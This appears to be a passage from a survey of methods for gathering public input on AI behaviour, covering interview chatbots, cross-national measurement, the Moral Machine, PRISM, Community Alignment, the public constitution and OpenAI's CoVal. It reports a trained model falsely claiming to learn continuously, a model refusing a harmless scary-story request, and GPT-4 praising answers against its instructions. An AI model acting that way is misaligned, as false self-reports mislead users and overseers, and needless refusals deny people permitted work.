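Developers usually instruct chatbot interviewers not to ask leading questions. The interviewer in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), for example, was told to ask open, non-leading questions and then request details or examples. Models don't always follow such instructions. In the 2024 seminar, GPT-4 praised answers although it had been told not to judge them, and it missed follow-ups that it had asked in earlier tests with a slightly different prompt. Before the German study, Wuttke and colleagues had assistants pose as difficult respondents, some giving nonsensical answers and others trying to sabotage the interview, and then revised the instructions to fix the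 problems they found. Developers would have to repeat such tests every time they changed the prompt or model.

*Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* compared four types of scripted follow-up and found that those about a person's specific experiences drew the best answers. Participants found requests for explanations more repetitive. The comparison measured the quality of the answers, so it does not show which type leads people least.

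If a chatbot asks everyone the same follow-ups, differences between answers cannot come from differences between questions. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* tests the drawbacks of this approach by asking its second group of participants four fixed follow-ups as well as ones the model made up for each person. The fixed exchanges were about a quarter shorter for the typical participant. A developer could combine the two by scripting the first follow-up to each core question, calculating any percentages from those answers, and letting the model improvise afterwards to find new ideas.

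Hackenburg and colleagues assigned participants at random to models from different companies, which makes it possible to compare the models' effects. A developer can do the same with interviewers, but needs a large sample. If two models each interview 250 people and about half of each group favours a rule, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is nearly 9 points. Reducing it to 4 points takes about 1,200 people per model. If all the models lean the same way, the comparison will not reveal that shared lean.

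In a blind audit, auditors can read a random selection of transcripts without knowing which model conducted them, and mark every leading question, every compliment and every condition missing from the final statement. The breach counts from the seminar show that such an audit is feasible and finds different faults in different interviewers. Auditors don't need to read every transcript. If they read 100 of 500 and find a seriously leading question in ten, the rate in the full set is probably between 5% and 15%.

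*How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* builds its themes from quotations extracted from its interview transcripts. The selection can be biased if a model chooses the quotations, but anyone can check a quotation against the transcript. Quoting participants directly also makes it harder to lose a condition such as "only with fellow Christians".

A developer that uses paraphrases can test how reliably approval indicates an accurate paraphrase by showing a small random group a deliberately wrong version and correcting it afterwards. Suppose 95% of the other participants approve their paraphrase. If 30% of the test group approve the wrong version, the formula above implies that about 93% of the real paraphrases were right, but if 80% approve it, the formula implies that only 75% were right.

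## Cross-national studies of values and answering habits

When one chatbot interviews people in many countries, differences between their answers do not always reflect differences in values. Suppose a developer asks people in two countries to rate their agreement with the statement "A chatbot should give its own view on abortion" from 1 to 7, and the averages are 5.1 and 4.3. People in the first country may favor the idea more, or they may agree more readily with statements of any kind or prefer higher numbers. The translator may also have changed the statement's meaning. In French, "should" can become *devrait*, which is about as strong as the English word, or *doit*, which is closer to "must".

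A developer who asks only one question cannot tell whether a difference between countries comes from people's values, a habit of choosing high numbers, or a poor translation. Other questions in the survey help to separate these causes. A habit of choosing high numbers also affects answers about unrelated subjects, such as food or traffic. A poor translation usually affects only the mistranslated question. A real difference in values should appear in several differently worded questions on the same subject, and ideally in what people do.

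### Three levels of measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the condition that a question measures the same thing, on the same scale, in every group. To test it, researchers ask several questions about one attitude and assume that each answer depends on that attitude in a simple way:

answer = starting point + slope × attitude + random error

The weakest level of measurement invariance, configural invariance, requires the same questions to group together in every country. It fails if, in one country but not another, people who want a chatbot's view on abortion also tend to want its view on religion. Metric invariance also requires equal slopes, so that a given change in attitude moves the answers by the same amount everywhere. Scalar invariance also requires equal starting points, so that two people with the same attitude give the same answer on average wherever they live.

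In this invented example, the attitude runs from 0 to 10. Its true average is 5 in country A and 6 in country B. In both countries, young people average 2 points higher than older people.

| | How answers arise | Average answer | Gap between young and old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 + 0.5 × attitude | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Country B, scalar invariance holds | 2 + 0.5 × attitude | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Country B, only metric invariance holds | 1 + 0.5 × attitude | 4.0 | 1.0 |
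| Country B, only configural invariance holds | 2 + 0.3 × attitude | 3.8 | 0.6 |

With scalar invariance, the developer correctly sees more support in country B. With only metric invariance, country B wrongly appears less supportive than country A, but the age gap is still right. With only configural invariance, both comparisons are wrong.

Researchers check whether the model fits the data noticeably worse when they force the slopes and starting points to be equal across countries. A scale can pass this test even if people in one country rate every statement a point higher out of habit, because their answers look just like a stronger attitude. Researchers can detect this habit by mixing statements for and against the idea.

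### Tests on the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey has asked people in dozens of countries about religion, family, work and politics since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised many of the differences between countries in two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in decisions. Several studies of AI use these dimensions.

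Both have done poorly in invariance tests. LCSR (2015), a set of seminar slides from the Laboratory for Comparative Social Research in Russia, lists two studies of them, one by Hermann Dülmer and one by José Alemán and Dwayne Woods, and neither study found invariance across countries. The slides also list six studies that found problems with an older scale of "post-materialist" values. In several of these, the problem was that the scale's questions did not all measure the same thing.

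*The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) tested a later index that Welzel built to measure how much people value freedom of choice and equal opportunities. The index was not invariant across countries, or even across broad cultural zones, and it mixed different kinds of values. However, its measure of pro-choice values, meaning acceptance of abortion, divorce and homosexuality, was comparable when Sokolov allowed for small differences between countries rather than requiring exact equality. This test, reported in the paper's supplement, used every country in the survey's first six waves. A developer can therefore compare acceptance of abortion across countries with more confidence than how much people value freedom in general. But this result does not show that answers to a new question about what a chatbot should say about abortion would also be comparable.

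Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that such failures matter less than critics think. If nearly everyone in a country gives the lowest possible answer, the answers vary too little to correlate strongly across questions, so a sound scale can fail. They prefer to check whether a scale is related to other measures as theory predicts. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, a reply to them, counters that statistical methods exist for answers bunched at the end of a scale, and that a correlation with an outside measure is informative only if the scale is already comparable across countries. This last objection is strong, because answering habits can themselves vary with a country's wealth or institutions.

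A scale can fail the strictest test and still be useful. The values scale in the European Social Survey reaches metric invariance, so researchers can study how values relate to age or education in different countries. They can compare its country averages only within certain groups of countries.

### Acquiescence, extreme answers and reference groups

Acquiescence and extreme answering both differ between countries. *Response Styles in Rating Scales* (van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen, 2004) compared six European countries and found more of both in the Mediterranean countries, especially Greece, than in the north-west. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) found that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than North American students, and that students in the United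 States chose the ends of the scale most often. These differences were small and had little effect on the averages.

Extreme answering distorts results more when a developer reports only strong opinions. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries agree with a rule. If a third of those who agree tick "strongly agree" in one country and two-thirds do in the other, strong support appears to be 20% in the first and 40% in the second.

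Anne-Wil Harzing's *Response Styles in Cross-National Survey Research* (2006), a study of 26 countries, reports that people gave answers closer to the middle of the scale when the questionnaire was in English and more extreme answers when it was in their native language. An English-only study could therefore make non-native speakers look more moderate than they are.

The reference-group effect can hide real differences between countries, because people rate themselves against those around them. A woman whose friends all confide in chatbots may call her own trust in chatbots "low", while a man with the same habits in a more sceptical town calls his "high". In *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002), Steven Heine and colleagues noted that experts on the two regions agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but standard rating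 scales did not show the difference. When the researchers told people which group to compare themselves with, the expected difference grew.

### Samples from Western countries

Researchers have tested many findings about human psychology in only a few similar countries, so this problem has never arisen for those findings. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, 2010) cites a count of participants in leading psychology journals, which found that 96% came from Western industrialised countries, with 12% of the world's population, and 68% from the United States alone. The paper coined the term WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

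Henrich and his co-authors argue that people in Western societies are often unusual, even in basic perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Americans were among the most susceptible people in the studies they review, while San foragers in southern Africa were hardly affected. A finding from one Western country may hold elsewhere, but researchers need to test it there.

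### The Moral Machine

Henrich later co-authored *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), one of the largest attempts to survey moral preferences worldwide. Visitors to the study's website see a self-driving car with failed brakes and choose which of two groups the car should kill. The groups vary on nine factors, including age, sex, fitness, social status and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The website was available in ten languages and collected about 40 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

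The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing a young character was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing an old one. Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 participants by how similar their preferences were, which produced three clusters:

- A "Western" cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
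- An "Eastern" cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for saving the young was much weaker.
- A "Southern" cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Its preference for saving the young was stronger, and its preference for saving humans over pets was weaker.

The clusters differ mostly in how strongly people hold a preference. They do not seem to result from translation, because they reappeared when Awad and colleagues included only participants who had looked at the pictures and never opened the written descriptions. Choosing between two pictures also prevents participants from agreeing with everything or ticking the end of a scale.

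Selection bias is harder to rule out. Awad and colleagues accept that the website's visitors, who found it through viral publicity, may not match their countries' populations. They argue that the results are reliable because they fit what is already known about these countries. For example, the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States in the World Values Survey, the more its moral choices differed from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. This supports the broad patterns, but a correlation of that size leaves plenty of room for error in any one country. Students in an internet café are also a narrower slice of the public in a poor country than in a rich one.

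### The missing option of equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain recruited through Prolific. A random half had to choose, for instance, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat both equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

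In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording of the answers in Bigman and Gray's first study. The first two options mention killing, but the third says only that the car should "treat the lives" of both groups equally. It could just as accurately have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. In a second study, Bigman and Gray used a less attractive third option, that the car should decide whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, though it stayed high for sex, fitness and status.

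The reply also includes unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After making their 13 choices, 585,531 visitors adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment.

| Factor | Moral Machine choices | Chose equal treatment (Bigman and Gray) | Most common view on the sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Weak preference for women | 98%, then 93% with the new wording | Equal treatment |
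| Fitness | Weak preference for the fit | 89% with the new wording | Equal treatment |
| Social status | Preference for higher status | 85% with the new wording | Equal treatment |
| Age | Strong preference for the young | About 80% with the first wording | Save the young |
| Crossing legally | Preference for the lawful | Under half with the new wording | Save the lawful |

The results from all three methods indicate that most people do not want a car to consider sex or fitness. The slider results on status support Bigman and Gray. Awad and colleagues suggest that the forced choices revealed a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

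The dispute over age remains open. The sliders may understate the wish for equality, because each started at a position estimated from the visitor's forced choices, and people often adjust too little from a starting point. Bigman and Gray's wording may overstate that wish. Their participants also came from two rich English-speaking countries, so their results don't establish whether people elsewhere want equal treatment as much.

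This gap affects how to read the clusters. The worldwide figure of 49 points for age could arise if 49% of people always saved the young and 51% ignored age, in which case a majority would favour equal treatment. The weaker preference in the Eastern cluster could mean that more people there respect the old or that more think age should not count, and a developer would write a different rule in each case.

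### PRISM

The Moral Machine covers an unusual kind of accident, but Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected judgments of ordinary conversations with chatbots for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Two groups of at least 300 people each matched the US and UK censuses on age, sex and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies and set quotas so that countries more active on Prolific would not dominate their regions. Even so, the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

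Participants first completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from a model. They largely agreed that it should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed widely on whether it should reflect their own values, and the average rating for this was 54. Each person then held about six conversations, two on any subject, two on something they valued and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

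People in different places raised different subjects, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Kirk and colleagues also ranked the models with a method inspired by PageRank, the algorithm used to order values in the moral graph trial. Compared with the overall ranking, one model ranked four places lower among Americans, another seven places lower in Asia, and a third seven places higher in Africa.

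Some of these changes in rank are probably due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the order of the top ten models was very unstable. Outside the United States and Britain, PRISM has fewer than 200 people per region on average. The ranking also depended on the subject of the conversation, which participants chose themselves. A model's lower rank in Asia could therefore reflect Asian participants' tastes, their choice of topics or chance differences in who was sampled.

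Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when only some people choose the model. They gave the decision to random groups from the US sample, found each group's favourite model, and measured how the whole sample and its subgroups had rated that model.

- Groups of 10 or 20 people picked a poorly rated model more often than groups of 100.
- A group of 100 men made worse choices for the whole population than a mixed group of the same size.
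- A group of 100 white people made slightly better choices for the whole population than a mixed group, but worse ones for people who were not white.

The last result is possible because an average mostly reflects the majority. Suppose 80% of people rate model X at 72 and model Y at 66, while the other 20% rate X at 60 and Y at 75. X has the higher average, 69.6 against 67.8, so a group drawn only from the majority will reliably choose it. A mixed group may pick Y by chance, which is worse on average but much better for the minority. A developer who chose X and reported only the average would not see that the minority rated it 15 points lower than Y.

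No sample would have satisfied everybody. Even the most popular model was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others.

### Community Alignment

PRISM's participants were English-speaking volunteers, so its results do not establish how a broader public would choose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a project led by Meta, surveyed 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited them to match each national population on age, sex, education and region. Participants read in English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and half of those in India chose English.

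Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for help with public speaking, and picked the best of four replies. For most requests, two replies leaned towards opposite ends of an Inglehart-Welzel dimension, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a model's default answer. The researchers averaged each person's choices into a score for each dimension.

The scores varied widely within every country but little between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the requests were about everyday matters, not politics. The World Values Survey questions behind the two dimensions are about God, abortion and national pride, topics on which countries differ more.

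Noise could also produce this pattern. Each participant saw about seven requests per dimension, each with three prepared replies scored 0, 0.5 and 1. Someone who picked replies at random would typically have an average about 0.15 above or below 0.5. Random picking would therefore spread scores within each country without creating differences between countries. Choosing replies for their tone or clarity would have much the same effect. The survey is good evidence that national cultures do not sharply divide people on such requests, but weaker evidence about how much individuals' values differ.

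Models' answers varied far less than people's. In English, 21 models leaned almost entirely towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers. A chatbot interviewer whose values change with the language it uses may also ask different follow-up questions.

When people rank model answers, they can only express preferences among the answers they are shown. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers from one model included no traditional or survival-oriented reply, so a participant who wanted one could not choose it. Zhang and colleagues found that asking one model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

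They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid participants in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. For each of 2,582 requests, at least ten people compared the same replies, so researchers can study how they disagree.

### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which worked with Anthropic on its public constitution, asks about AI in far more countries. CIP's *Global Dialogues* recruits people through Prolific for online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, in which they answer questions and respond to one another's statements. According to CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, more than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part in seven rounds. Among the findings:

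- 58% trust chatbots more than their elected representatives.
- 55% trust chatbots, but only about 34% trust the companies that make them.
- 67% use AI for emotional support at least once a month.
- 81% consider AI a valuable educational tool for children, but 87% fear that children will depend on it emotionally.

The gap between trust in chatbots and trust in companies is fairly robust to answering habits because the same people rated both, so a person who always picks high numbers raises both figures. The comparison with elected representatives is harder to interpret across countries because it depends on opinions of parliaments as well as of AI, and Swiss and Venezuelan participants have very different politicians in mind.

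CIP describes one round of 1,000 people from around 70 countries as a "stratified representative sample". Stratification balances groups such as countries or ages, but only among people on Prolific. The platform overrepresents AI users, which may inflate the figure for emotional support. With about 14 people per country, the margin of error for a single country would be 26 percentage points even in a random sample. The figures therefore describe an international pool of online participants and cannot support comparisons between countries. The same caution applies to OpenAI's 19-country sample.

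### What carries over from an American sample

Some results from the United States also hold elsewhere. In the Moral Machine, people in all three country clusters tended to save more lives and to save humans over animals. In Community Alignment, Americans disagreed with one another about everyday requests in much the same way as Indians did. Both American and British participants wanted self-driving cars to ignore a victim's sex. A developer who asks Americans how a chatbot should help with a wedding toast has some reason to expect similar answers from Italians.

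Other results varied by place. The preference for the young was stronger in some clusters than in others, as was the preference for higher-status people, which was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Kirk and colleagues' regional rankings also suggest that preferences vary by place, though less reliably.

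The 500 Americans in the moral graph trial discussed abortion, the attack on the Capitol and a homework scenario. Attitudes to abortion differ greatly between countries, the attack is an American event, and even responses to the homework scenario may vary by country. That scenario's best-known arrow leads from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", and deference to authority helps separate traditional from secular-rational values. Parents in a more traditional country might accept the arrow, reject it or reverse it. The American graph is therefore best treated as a list of values to test in other countries.

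### Remedies

Question writers in each country can start from situations people there face instead of translating an American list of questions. Zhang and colleagues dropped some requests that made no sense abroad, such as one about how to get a good score on the SAT, an American university entrance test. A writer in India could have replaced it with a question about Indian entrance exams. However, answers to different questions are not directly comparable, so a developer also needs some questions common to all countries.

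For the common questions, two translators can each produce a version, and then a reviewer who knows survey design helps them compare the two. An adjudicator settles any disagreements, and the team tests the result on a few local people before using it. This works better than having one person translate the text and another translate it back, because a clumsy literal translation can still translate back into perfect English. In a country with many bilingual people, the developer can also randomly assign bilingual participants a language, as in a split-ballot experiment. The Indian participants in Community Alignment chose their own language, so a difference between the Hindi and English groups could also reflect education or region.

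**Anchoring vignettes** are short fixed examples that everybody rates on the same scale they use for their own answers. For example, a developer that asks people how opinionated a chatbot should be, from 1 to 5, might also ask them to rate two imaginary chatbots, one that gives its view only on request and one that volunteers it.

| | Participant in country A | Participant in country B |
|---|---|---|
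| Rating of the chatbot that answers on request | 2 | 4 |
| Rating of the chatbot that volunteers its view | 4 | 5 |
| How opinionated a chatbot should be | 3 | 3 |
| Position relative to the examples | Between them | Below both |

Two participants in different countries can both answer 3 on a rating scale even though one wants a much more reticent chatbot. Researchers can correct for this by asking participants to rate the same fictional people as well as themselves. Gary King and colleagues demonstrated the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). People in China had rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico had, but the order reversed after the researchers adjusted for ratings of the same fictional citizens. The correction works only if people everywhere understand the examples in the same way and judge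 themselves by the standard they apply to the examples. It also takes extra interview time.

A pooled average can hide disagreement between countries. If support for a rule is 80%, 70%, 40%, 40% and 40% in five equally sized national samples, the pooled figure is 54%, although most people in three of the countries do not support it. Weighting by population raises a different problem, because India would determine about two-thirds of the result in a pool of the five Community Alignment countries. Neither weighting is neutral, so a developer should publish each country's figure and its margin of error before calculating any global figure, and explain its choice of weights.

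## Public input exercises run by AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how AI should behave, in exercises with about 1,000 to 80,000 participants. Each time, the organisers first chose what participants would react to, then condensed thousands of answers into a much shorter record.

### Who wrote the public constitution

In 2023 Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults through the survey company PureSpectrum to vote on rules for a chatbot. They considered advertising on social media, asking their own contacts, or starting from groups such as Black in AI, but chose a matched sample as a manageable first step.

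Two screening questions limited participation to people who said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT have never talked about it at home. Quotas for age and income do not correct for this, because any retired women in the sample, for example, would still be ones who discuss AI.

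The screen was a response to rambling, off-topic text from pilot participants, but it may have let in some of the people it was meant to keep out. If the form accepted several answers, a careless respondent who ticked every topic would have passed.

### Seed statements

The organisers opened the vote with 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference to the result, because 275 statements were eventually open to votes and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

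Nine of the 21 seed statements reappear among the 75 principles of the public constitution, some of them merged with participants' statements. Five of those nine were among the seven the organisers had borrowed from Anthropic. Participants voted for these ideas but did not come up with them. The seeds could also have kept influencing what people proposed after the first few had voted.

Huang and colleagues illustrate public disagreement with two "conflicting public statements" that failed to win over both opinion groups. One puts the common good above individual preferences, and the other puts individual liberty above collective welfare. Both are word-for-word copies of seed statements, so the organisers chose the subject of the disagreement, though the disagreement itself may be real.

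A developer could measure the effect of seeds by randomly assigning participants to two simultaneous votes, each with a different set of seeds. Principles that emerge from both votes are unlikely to depend on the seeds.

### Moderation

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and only about a quarter of that number remained after moderation. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated them alone, using criteria it had agreed on with Anthropic beforehand. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicated, irrelevant or technically infeasible, and those about a product's features rather than its values. Huang and colleagues do not say how many statements were removed for each reason, but if most were duplicates, few distinct views were lost.

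Some of the removed statements did express values. One participant proposed keeping AI away from people with a criminal record, and another wanted the AI to report illegal activity. Huang and colleagues excluded the second because a chatbot could not report anything, whatever its constitution said. A model that can send emails could report a user, so a developer running the exercise today would have a reason to keep that statement.

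### From votes to principles

To enter the constitution, a statement needed a group-aware consensus of about 0.723. With two opinion groups, this means roughly 85% agreement in each, since 0.85 × 0.85 is 0.7225. The 38,252 votes come to at most about 140 per statement, or 70 per group if the groups were the same size. Even with random samples, the margin of error for a statement at the cut-off would be about 0.10. The median score was 0.70, just below the cut-off, so chance probably determined whether many statements near the middle of the list were included.

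Huang and colleagues conclude that participants largely agreed on how a chatbot should behave. The format encouraged agreement because people voted on one statement at a time and didn't have to weigh it against another. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, would also raise the scores. Anyone can check for it by counting how many people in the published data agreed with both of the conflicting seed statements.

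Vague wording also makes agreement easier. The final principles include choosing the response that is "most acceptable" and the one that "has the most good qualities". Hardly anyone would vote against these, but they give a model almost no guidance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to apply it.

The team merged similar statements, reducing ten about objectivity to four principles and thirteen about honesty and accuracy to eight. But repetition can be a sign of what matters to people, and Anthropic's own constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless". In their October 2023 account of the project, Huang and colleagues say that keeping duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion, and that they are unsure whether merging was the right choice.

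Merging statements can also introduce mistakes. The published table of merged statements lists the wrong original statements for a principle about accepting all types of people. It instead repeats two statements about asking users for clarification. Readers can trace the principle to its original statements only because the project also released its raw data.

### How far the public differed from Anthropic

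The researchers counted about half of the concepts in the two constitutions as overlapping. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) took this as a sign of how removed Silicon Valley can be from people outside the industry. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, which prints both constitutions, calls the overlap "moderate" and stresses the public principles' greater focus on objectivity and accessibility.

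The 50% figure is weak evidence for either reading, because a principle can be missing from the public list for different reasons. Anthropic's constitution favours responses that would be unobjectionable if shared with children. The public constitution has no such principle, perhaps because nobody proposed one.

The evidence of a difference is stronger on subjects that participants could vote on. Four of Anthropic's principles concern offence to non-Western or less wealthy cultures, and three discourage the model from appearing to give medical, legal or financial advice. The organisers included a seed statement on each subject in the vote, but neither made it into the public constitution. Both could still have had broad support, since a statement with 80% support in both groups would have scored 0.64 and missed the cut.

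### The model trained on the public's principles

Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and refused more often to give opinions on political questions. The two models did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge.

People who compared the models' answers found little difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the paper reports a barely significant advantage for Anthropic's constitution, while the October 2023 account reports no significant difference. The advantage is small in any case, at 22 Elo points, which is equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper's table also labels the scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result if the label is correct.

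A principle can lose its original meaning when it is reworded for training. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. The organisers therefore had to turn statements about what an AI should do into instructions for choosing a response. One statement, presumably a wish that AI should not be frightening, became "Choose the response that is least scary". The trained model then refused a request for a scary story about death, though few of the people who voted for the statement are likely to have meant to rule out scary stories.

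Another principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When a user asked whether it could learn new things, the public model claimed to learn continuously. The other model replied, more accurately, that it does not change through experience. The principle expressed a wish for AI to improve, but it rewarded the model for saying that it improves, although the same constitution asks for truthful answers.

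Two of the researchers wrote prompts designed to bring out differences, so these examples do not show how often such answers occur. The experiment may also understate the effect of public input. Huang and colleagues trained both models on the same prompts and call this "likely a mistake", because some public principles may not be relevant to any of those prompts. For instance, a principle about people with disabilities has little effect if hardly any prompts involve disability.

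CIP, which helped to run the project, called it a success and said the process excited it more than the model did.

### OpenAI's ranking study

OpenAI's August 2025 study used concrete cases instead of general rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each judged replies to between 5 and 20 prompts. Each prompt had four replies. A language model wrote three to reflect different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

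Showing people the replies avoids some of the public constitution's problems, because they know what they are choosing. "Least scary" would have looked quite different next to a reply that refused to write a ghost story. But participants could react only to situations that OpenAI had thought of. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later report on the same data, explains that the prompts came from principles already in the Model Spec, such as expressing uncertainty and avoiding erotica. Someone worried about a subject the Model Spec does not mention had no obvious way to raise it.

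Participants also judged each case on its own. In OpenAI's example, people choosing between replies that contain erotica did not have to consider children's safety. Someone who accepts an explicit reply to one adult may not accept a rule allowing such replies to millions of users of unknown age.

OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to its rules, the Model Spec, and compared the results with the participants' choices. The two matched about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. If the 80% refers to pairs of replies, random guessing would match 50% of the time.

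The 80% is an imperfect measure of support for OpenAI's rules. The company acknowledges that the ranker had learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. The ranker and the participants might both rank clear, well-organised replies higher, regardless of the rules. A simple control would have the same model rank the replies without the Model Spec. If its rankings still matched people's 78% of the time, the rules would explain very little of the agreement.

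OpenAI then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to the participants' choices. In one approach, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that raised the ranker's agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the feedback and proposed changes, and a model checked them against people's written explanations. The researcher inferred that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated approach missed. Both approaches turned reactions to particular replies into general rules that participants never saw.

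### CoVal

For CoVal, OpenAI used the part of the data in which participants said what a good reply should do. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria supplied by OpenAI from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add and rate their own. The published dataset contains about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

On average, 16.7 people judged each prompt. If a third of them lived in the United States, about 11 people represented the other 18 countries, or 0.6 per country. Researchers can see from the data that people disagreed about a prompt, but there are too few people per country to tell whether Kenyans disagreed with Indians. To compare countries, they would have to pool many prompts on the same subject.

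The criteria that participants wrote have even less behind them, because nobody except the author rated them. Prompts have 15.4 criteria on average, and OpenAI supplied six, so around nine of every fifteen probably rest on one person's rating. This is no problem for collecting ideas, but Hitzig and colleagues also use the ratings to score models' replies. Each criterion that a reply satisfies contributes:

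contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The fourth root of 1 is 1 and the fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that 16 people rated counts only twice as much as an equally rated one with a single rater. If one participant adds a criterion and gives it a 10, it contributes 10 points, while a supplied criterion that 16 people give an average of 4 contributes only 8.

The full dataset can also contain contradictions. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having several wives) in rural Senegal. Under one criterion, the reply should avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it. Under another, it should include relevant Islamic context. A developer who tried to satisfy every criterion would have to do both.

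A smaller version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria that do not conflict for each prompt. A language model helps merge the criteria, and people review the result. For the polygyny question, CoVal-core leaves out both criteria about religion. Hitzig and colleagues say this version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants.

The effect is clearest in a prompt where a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four core criteria is that the reply should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, and another is that it should stay neutral and avoid personal opinions. These are hard to combine, although the selection was meant to remove conflicts. Many religious parents would reject the first criterion, and a developer who saw only the core version would not know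 whether any participant had rejected it.

### A check with fresh participants

Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new replies to 140 of the prompts. They brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new ones from 31 countries. Each person ranked three replies to a prompt: the original favourite, a rewrite designed to meet more of the criteria, and one designed only to be clearer and more helpful.

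In both groups, people preferred the reply with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time. When Hitzig and colleagues compared the scores with everyone's combined ranking, the two agreed on about 75% of pairs. The figures are compatible because people disagree with one another. For example, if participants split 70 to 30 on every pair and the higher-scoring reply is the majority's favourite in 75% of pairs, individuals prefer the higher-scoring reply 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of the time. Even if the majority's favourite always scored higher, that figure would be only 70%.

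The new participants had not written or rated any of the criteria, so their similar results are evidence that the scores reflect more than the original group's quirks. But both groups were volunteers and saw prompts that OpenAI had selected, so the check cannot reveal a bias that both groups shared or a subject that the prompts left out. It also provides little evidence about individual countries, because it had fewer than ten new participants per country on average.

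On the original replies, the full version of CoVal matched the participants' combined ranking on 61% of pairs, well below the Model Spec ranker's 80%, though the two percentages may not measure agreement in the same way. Surprisingly, a model applying OpenAI's rules seemed to predict people's choices better than criteria those people had written and rated. This fits the suspicion that the ranker did well partly because it was trained on human preferences. The scoring formula may also have lost much of what people meant.

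### Anthropic's interviews with its users

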